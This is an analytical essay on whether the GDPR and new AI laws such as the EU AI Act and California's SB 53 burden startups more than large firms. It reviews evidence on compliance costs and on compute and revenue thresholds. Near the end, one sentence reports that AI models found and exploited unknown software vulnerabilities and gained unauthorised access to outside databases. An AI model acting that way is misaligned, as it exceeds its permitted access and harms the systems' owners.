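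The published version puts the average loss at only 2.1% of profits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a study of data law with a focus on India, calls that loss "real but modest" and treats the heavier burden on small firms as the robust result. Spending surveys, cloud bills and profits all suggest that small firms were hit harder, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Anyone who quotes a 12% loss for small companies, as Perault and Ramaswamy do, should mention that the average estimate shrank before publication.

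### New apps

For their 2022 paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. This is evidence about newcomers, but the headline figures count apps rather than firms and do not compare small developers with large ones.

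Defenders of the law reply that some of the lost apps were intrusive or had hardly any users. A flashlight app that collected its users' locations counts as one exit, just as a useful app does. This reply is stronger for apps that left the market than for apps that never launched, because nobody can know which of the unlaunched apps would have succeeded.

The GDPR may not have caused the exits at all. Martin and von Grafenstein side with the computer scientists Kollnig and Binns, who pointed out that Google changed its review process and purged low-quality apps in the same period. Apple's App Store, where developers faced the same law, had no comparable wave of exits. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue, so a developer with trouble in Europe had good reason to keep selling elsewhere. The comparison with Apple is the strongest of these points, and it makes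 the one-third figure a poor basis for any argument about regulation.

### Venture capital

The investment studies, including the work by Wagman that Perault has mentioned, also concern new firms. Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated in 2021 that monthly venture deals in Europe fell 26.1% relative to the United States. Martin and von Grafenstein note that European venture investment kept growing in absolute terms until 2021. They add that the relative fall was steeper for younger companies and those that rely more on data, and that American investors accounted for most of the relative fall.

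The first version of a follow-up paper on those American investors, released in 2025, found 21% fewer deals led by US investors, worth about $1.6 billion a year, with a partial recovery later. It found no significant fall among EU investors. The current version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), uses a stricter method on deals from 2014 to 2019.

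In a simple comparison of Europe with the United States, anything that put American investors off Europe in 2018 looks like an effect of the GDPR. The new version uses a triple-difference design, which also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. Suppose deals in Europe fell by 15% in data-heavy industries and by 5% in the others, while deals in the United States rose by 10% in data-heavy industries and stayed level in the others. Data-heavy industries then did 10 points worse than the others in Europe and 10 points better in the United States, so the estimated effect is a loss of 20 points. A general loss of interest in Europe would cancel out because it would affect both kinds of European industry, and a worldwide boom in data businesses would cancel out because it would affect both regions. The drawback is that any harm the GDPR did to less data-heavy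 industries cancels out too.

By this method, the GDPR led to a relative decline of 19.2% in funding rounds where startups in data-heavy European industries had American investors and no EU ones. The figure is therefore not an update of the 26.1% or a measure of the fall in European venture funding as a whole. If an EU fund joined a round that Americans would otherwise have financed alone, the round would drop out of the count even though the startup got its money.

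Jin and colleagues also found that established US investors less often led a group of investors or invested alone. This may affect more than funding, because a lead investor usually evaluates the company and organises the round. Losing American backers hurts a European startup and probably helps the incumbents it might have challenged, though the study doesn't measure how those incumbents did.

### AI firms and access to data

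There is little direct evidence on AI companies. Bessen, Impink and colleagues surveyed commercial AI startups for *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* (2020) and found that those with customers in Europe were more likely to report costly changes, such as creating a job to handle the GDPR or moving resources to compliance. The survey included no large AI companies for comparison, and it relied on the startups' own reports from before the current generation of AI models.

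German surveys cover a wider range of firms. In 2024, 52% of firms surveyed by Bitkom, a digital industry association, said that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier. The research institute ZEW, which has less of a stake in the answer, found that 24% of firms in the information economy said the same, up from 13% in 2020. Neither figure separates small firms from large ones, so they don't show which suffered more.

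A few of the studies that Martin and von Grafenstein review suggest that, compliance costs aside, privacy law can favour large AI firms by making data harder to buy. After California passed a privacy law that restricted the trade in data, makers of voice-controlled AI products that already held large stores of their own data did better than those that didn't. When a large European telecom company asked its customers for consent again under the GDPR, the share agreeing to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let it share their data with third parties. Consent rates like these put a newcomer that needs to buy data at a disadvantage to a company that can collect it from millions of its own customers, even if the newcomer's compliance costs are low.

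One study, by contrast, found that among large American financial corporations, those with more European business invested more in AI five years after the GDPR took effect, apparently because the law had forced them to put their data in order. The study covers only 11 companies, but if its finding is right, the GDPR gave large firms another advantage.

### A sceptical review that still finds harm

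Martin and von Grafenstein began with the working title "Much Ado about Little?" because they expected modest effects at most. Besides the cloud and app studies, they reject a widely discussed paper in which Yom-Tov and Ofran claimed that the GDPR drove clinical trials out of Europe. That paper grouped EU countries with others that had never adopted the GDPR, drew a single trend through years of large fluctuations, and did not account for Covid's effect on trials.

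Even without these three papers, they conclude from the venture capital studies and surveys of German firms that the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation in Europe. In Bitkom's surveys since 2020, at least 56% of companies each year said that the GDPR had stopped or prevented innovation projects, compared with 14% in 2019. The law's real effect is unlikely to have quadrupled in a year, and Bitkom lobbies for the companies it surveys.

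The ZEW data show milder effects. Researchers who analysed them found no fall in total innovation up to 2020, but they did find a small shift from products new to the market, whose sales fell by 0.9%, to products new only to the firm, whose sales rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger firms were among those that drove the shift, which is modest evidence that the law affected firms unequally. The review does not cover market structure, and its conclusion is mainly about Europe as a whole.

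Martin and von Grafenstein, who wrote the paper together, disagree about what to do. Martin wants legislators to loosen the rules on collecting and using data, and expects this to lower compliance costs. Von Grafenstein thinks the GDPR is more flexible than most firms realise and blames legal uncertainty and an anxious compliance culture, above all in Germany. The GDPR already provides for industry codes of conduct and certificates that are supposed to take account of small firms' needs, but regulators have made the procedures so complicated that hardly anyone uses them.

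## Does the GDPR evidence apply to AI laws?

The GDPR's record is a reasonable guide to AI laws that reach many developers and business users, because the GDPR's core duties are similarly broad and bind firms of every size. It is a poor guide to AI laws that reach only frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models of their time.

| Law | Whom it binds | Size threshold | Status |
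|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and business users of AI in sensitive uses or regulated products | None | Start on 2 December 2027 (sensitive uses) and 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Developers and business users of AI that helps decide on jobs, loans, housing and the like | Users with fewer than 50 employees escape some duties | In 2025 legislators moved the start to 30 June 2026 |
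| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 10²⁶ training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | 10²⁵ training operations, with no revenue test | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

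Training operations are the arithmetic steps computers perform to build a model. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI.

### The broad laws

A startup that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, even if it has five employees. It will have to manage and document the system's risks, check its training data, keep logs and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Much of this work costs about the same whether the startup has ten customers or ten thousand.

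Renda and colleagues at the think tank CEPS estimated part of it in a 2021 study for the European Commission. By their estimate, a firm with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a firm with revenue of €2 million, the set-up alone would cost 10% to 17% of a year's revenue. For a firm with revenue of €2 billion, it would cost less than 0.02%, and a firm that large may well already have such a system. The estimate predates the final text of the Act, but it describes the kind of fixed cost the Little Tech argument depends on.

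The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small firms than the GDPR does. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, whereas the GDPR's maximum for the same firm is €20 million.

Nobody can yet measure how the high-risk duties affect competition, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Colorado's governor backed a federal moratorium that would have stopped him from enforcing his state's own AI law, as Perault pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025. Both decisions show that politicians worry about the cost of these laws, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

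The European Commission has also proposed loosening the GDPR itself. In May 2025 it proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees from record-keeping unless their processing is likely to pose a high risk. The current exemption excludes most software startups because it covers only "occasional" processing, a condition the proposal would drop. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that firms report only high-risk data breaches, and within 96 hours instead of 72. Neither change becomes law until the European Parliament and the member states agree. The changes would save small firms some paperwork but would not remove the shared liability that may have led websites to prefer Google to smaller vendors.

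### Can a threshold protect startups?

The main rebuttal to the Little Tech argument is that a law can exempt small firms or go easier on them. Avi Goldfarb's testimony on openparliament.ca supports the general idea. He blamed the GDPR for helping the largest companies but thought Canada's privacy and AI bill was friendlier to startups. This was his expert opinion of a draft, and it was never tested because the bill lapsed in January 2025.

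California's legislators tried to exempt startups. A committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California State Assembly analysis. After opposition to the bill, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a later Assembly analysis.

According to the National Law Review, the final law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the most demanding duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, compared with a GDPR maximum of at least 4%.

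Perault doubts that most thresholds separate small firms from large ones. He and Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, set out the technical case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (May 2025). They start with training cost, which is hard to assign when one company builds on another's model. Their best example is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by further training an open model from Meta. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but the total is closer to $1 billion if it includes all the research that DeepSeek and Meta put into the underlying models.

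A startup in DeepSeek's position could not tell which figure a regulator would use, and might be unable to find out what the original developer had spent. Thresholds based on computing power can raise the same difficulty. California counts both the initial training run and any later fine-tuning, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act explained 2026*, so a startup that adapts another developer's very large model might have to include that developer's computing operations in its own total.

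Appenzeller also argues that any fixed amount of computing power is a "time bomb", because chips keep getting faster. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation with Perault, he said that AI chips had become about 1,000 times faster in ten years. Nvidia's widely used H100 reaches about four quadrillion (4 × 10¹⁵) operations per second. His figures allow a rough check of who could cross California's line:

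10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million hours on one chip

If the chips average 40% of that top speed, training takes about 17 million chip-hours and costs about $35 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The true cost could be several times higher, because the H100 reaches four quadrillion operations per second only in its least precise arithmetic. But Appenzeller says that a few doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, and that some startups spend that much on training within their first year. So the best-funded startups can cross the threshold. Europe's threshold, which DLA Piper (2025) contrasts with California's, is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Perault's objection is much stronger against the European rule because many more startups could cross that threshold.

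The "time bomb" is still years away, though. A single chip would have to be about 10,000 times faster than an H100 to perform 10²⁶ operations in a month, which would take about 13 years at Appenzeller's rate of progress. California also requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department to aim for definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. However, the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature may be slow to act on them.

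### Large developers below the line

A 2026 disclosure showed that compute thresholds can also miss models that advance the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. The count covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

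Anthropic, one of the world's largest AI developers, has therefore released leading models that fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The law can still apply to Anthropic, because a developer needs only one model above the computing-power threshold to count as a frontier developer. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that the largest Claude models exceed it. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a developer can release a leading model trained with less computing power without publishing one.

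Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but also more startups. Kaplan's figure therefore supports Appenzeller and Perault's claim that computing power is a poor measure of a company's size, although they worried that a threshold would cover small firms, not that it would miss large ones.

### Revenue thresholds

Appenzeller and Perault prefer a threshold based on revenue, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers. They consider $5 million, the figure in one Colorado proposal, too low to spare startups. They also mention much higher cutoffs of $100 billion in a Texas proposal and $550 billion in a federal antitrust bill.

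Those upper figures would exempt the companies the laws are meant to cover. A $550 billion revenue threshold would exempt Google's parent, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. The antitrust bill would have covered Google because it also counted a company's market value. A $100 billion threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic on their 2025 revenue. Any revenue threshold also misses a laboratory that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product on the market.

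SB 53's $500 million is a more sensible figure, and it is the kind of threshold Perault had asked for. He and Appenzeller still object that California would put a company they know of in the same category as Google, though it has only tens of employees and reached annualised revenue of $500 million after about 15 months of selling. Perault conceded that a policymaker could fairly reply that such a company can afford a general counsel. The company would also have some time to hire one, because SB 53's threshold is based on revenue earned in the previous calendar year, while annualised revenue projects current sales over a full year.

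The way California counts revenue may be a more serious problem for startups. The revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward the $500 million threshold, and Steptoe warns that affiliates could include major investors. If so, a startup with little revenue of its own could face the full duties because of its investors' revenue.

### A law for "five to ten companies"

Perault's deeper objection to narrow laws is that they accept that only a handful of companies will build the most capable models, and help bring that about. Their sponsors often reassure critics that a bill will cover only five or ten companies, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that this is "the thing we fear most". He wants a founder with five or ten engineers to be able to compete.

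The host, Nathan Labenz, replied that the market is already like that. When he asks people to name the top AI companies, they list three to ten. He attributes this to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. Perault agreed that the costs of computing power and data are natural barriers, but asked why the government should add another.

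A revenue threshold is a different sort of barrier from a licence. SB 53 does not limit how many companies may train frontier models, and it gives a newcomer below the threshold a small advantage, because the newcomer has lighter duties than the incumbents it competes with. The company takes on extra costs when it crosses the threshold, but these could deter growth only if they were large compared with the rewards of growing.

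Data on compliance spending under frontier AI laws are scarce, so the figure used here is a deliberately high guess. A developer that employed 20 compliance specialists at $500,000 each would spend $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million. For a startup spending $100 million to train a model, it would add 10% to the cost, which investors would notice, but training would still be by far the larger obstacle.

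The assumed compliance bill is trivial for the largest developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The company had spent $433 million in all of 2023. The compliance bill is about 0.025% of Anthropic's current annual rate of spending. That rate includes the cost of serving customers and everything else the company computes, so it overstates what a rival would need to train one model. Even so, the price of computing power must keep far more companies from building frontier models than SB 53 does.

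For the smallest teams, delay may be a better measure of the compliance burden than money. Appenzeller describes companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science, for whom writing an impact report would mean a serious delay. This is a good argument for exempting such teams from impact reports, and SB 53 mostly exempts them.

The exemption may not last. In November 2026 a California state agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators could still attach a threshold to these recommendations, but the proposal gives startups a reason to doubt that a narrow law will stay narrow. The independent testing would go further than the audits that legislators removed from SB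 53 a year earlier.

Differences between states add to the uncertainty. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, describes a Michigan bill that covers any company that spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of how much computing power it used. The foundation thinks it would be reasonable for other states to copy California's definitions.

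### Duties that arrive through customers

An exempt firm may have to comply anyway if its customers insist. The software entrepreneur Patrick McKenzie (2018), in *The regulatory environment impact startups*, described how a large customer's compliance department adds a line to its purchasing checklist requiring every vendor to attest that it complies with the GDPR. This includes small vendors that may think they can ignore the law. McKenzie had run a small business under American health privacy rules, which require annual staff training. He once held the session with only himself present and filed a record that he had attended.

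McKenzie offered no data, but the observation fits what happened to web technology vendors, which lost customers worried about their own liability. The same thing is most likely to happen under the broad AI laws. A bank that uses a startup's software to assess loans would have its own duties under the AI Act and would need the startup's documents to meet them.

Narrow laws put no such duties on the bank, so it has less reason to ask, though it might still do so out of caution. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance services, already advises companies to use the documents that SB 53 requires when they review AI vendors. If buyers come to expect a published safety framework from every vendor, an exempt startup will have to write one or explain why it has none. But answering a questionnaire is usually cheaper than undergoing an audit, and a startup that builds on a large developer's model can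 pass on that developer's documents.

### What the rules are for

A rule that favours large companies may still be worth having if it prevents irreversible harm, such as the laboratory pandemic in Labenz's example. Perault asked him how many constraints governments had put on biological research after COVID. Labenz knew of none, and Perault took this as a sign that society accepts the risk. It could equally mean that governments failed to learn from the pandemic.

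Labenz conceded that publishing a safety plan does little to prevent disaster. He values rules requiring such plans mainly because they keep the public from "flying blind" while companies privately use AI to build better AI. Perault replied that many disclosure mandates probably violate the First Amendment and give consumers little they can use. He would prefer a short fact sheet with details such as a model's training cutoff date. That would help someone asking a chatbot about last night's basketball game, but a regulator couldn't use it to learn whether an unreleased model can break into computer systems.

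When Labenz suggested rules that expire after three to five years, Perault compared them to making a runner carry a 20-pound backpack for the first mile. The comparison describes the burden of such rules well but leaves out any reason for imposing them.

Appenzeller has questioned whether there is much danger to guard against. He said in the a16z conversation, recorded after SB 53 became law in September 2025, that models "can't really innovate" and mostly repeat what is already on the internet. That claim is now harder to defend, because GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

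Perault doubts that such rules prevent many incidents, so the dispute is partly about numbers. If ten developers each spend $10 million a year on compliance, the direct cost is $100 million a year. The rules would cover that cost if they cut the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The required reduction would be larger if the rules also reduced competition, and smaller if the disaster were worse. Nobody knows how much SB 53 reduces the risk, but GovAI says one of the law's main purposes is to produce evidence about AI risks.
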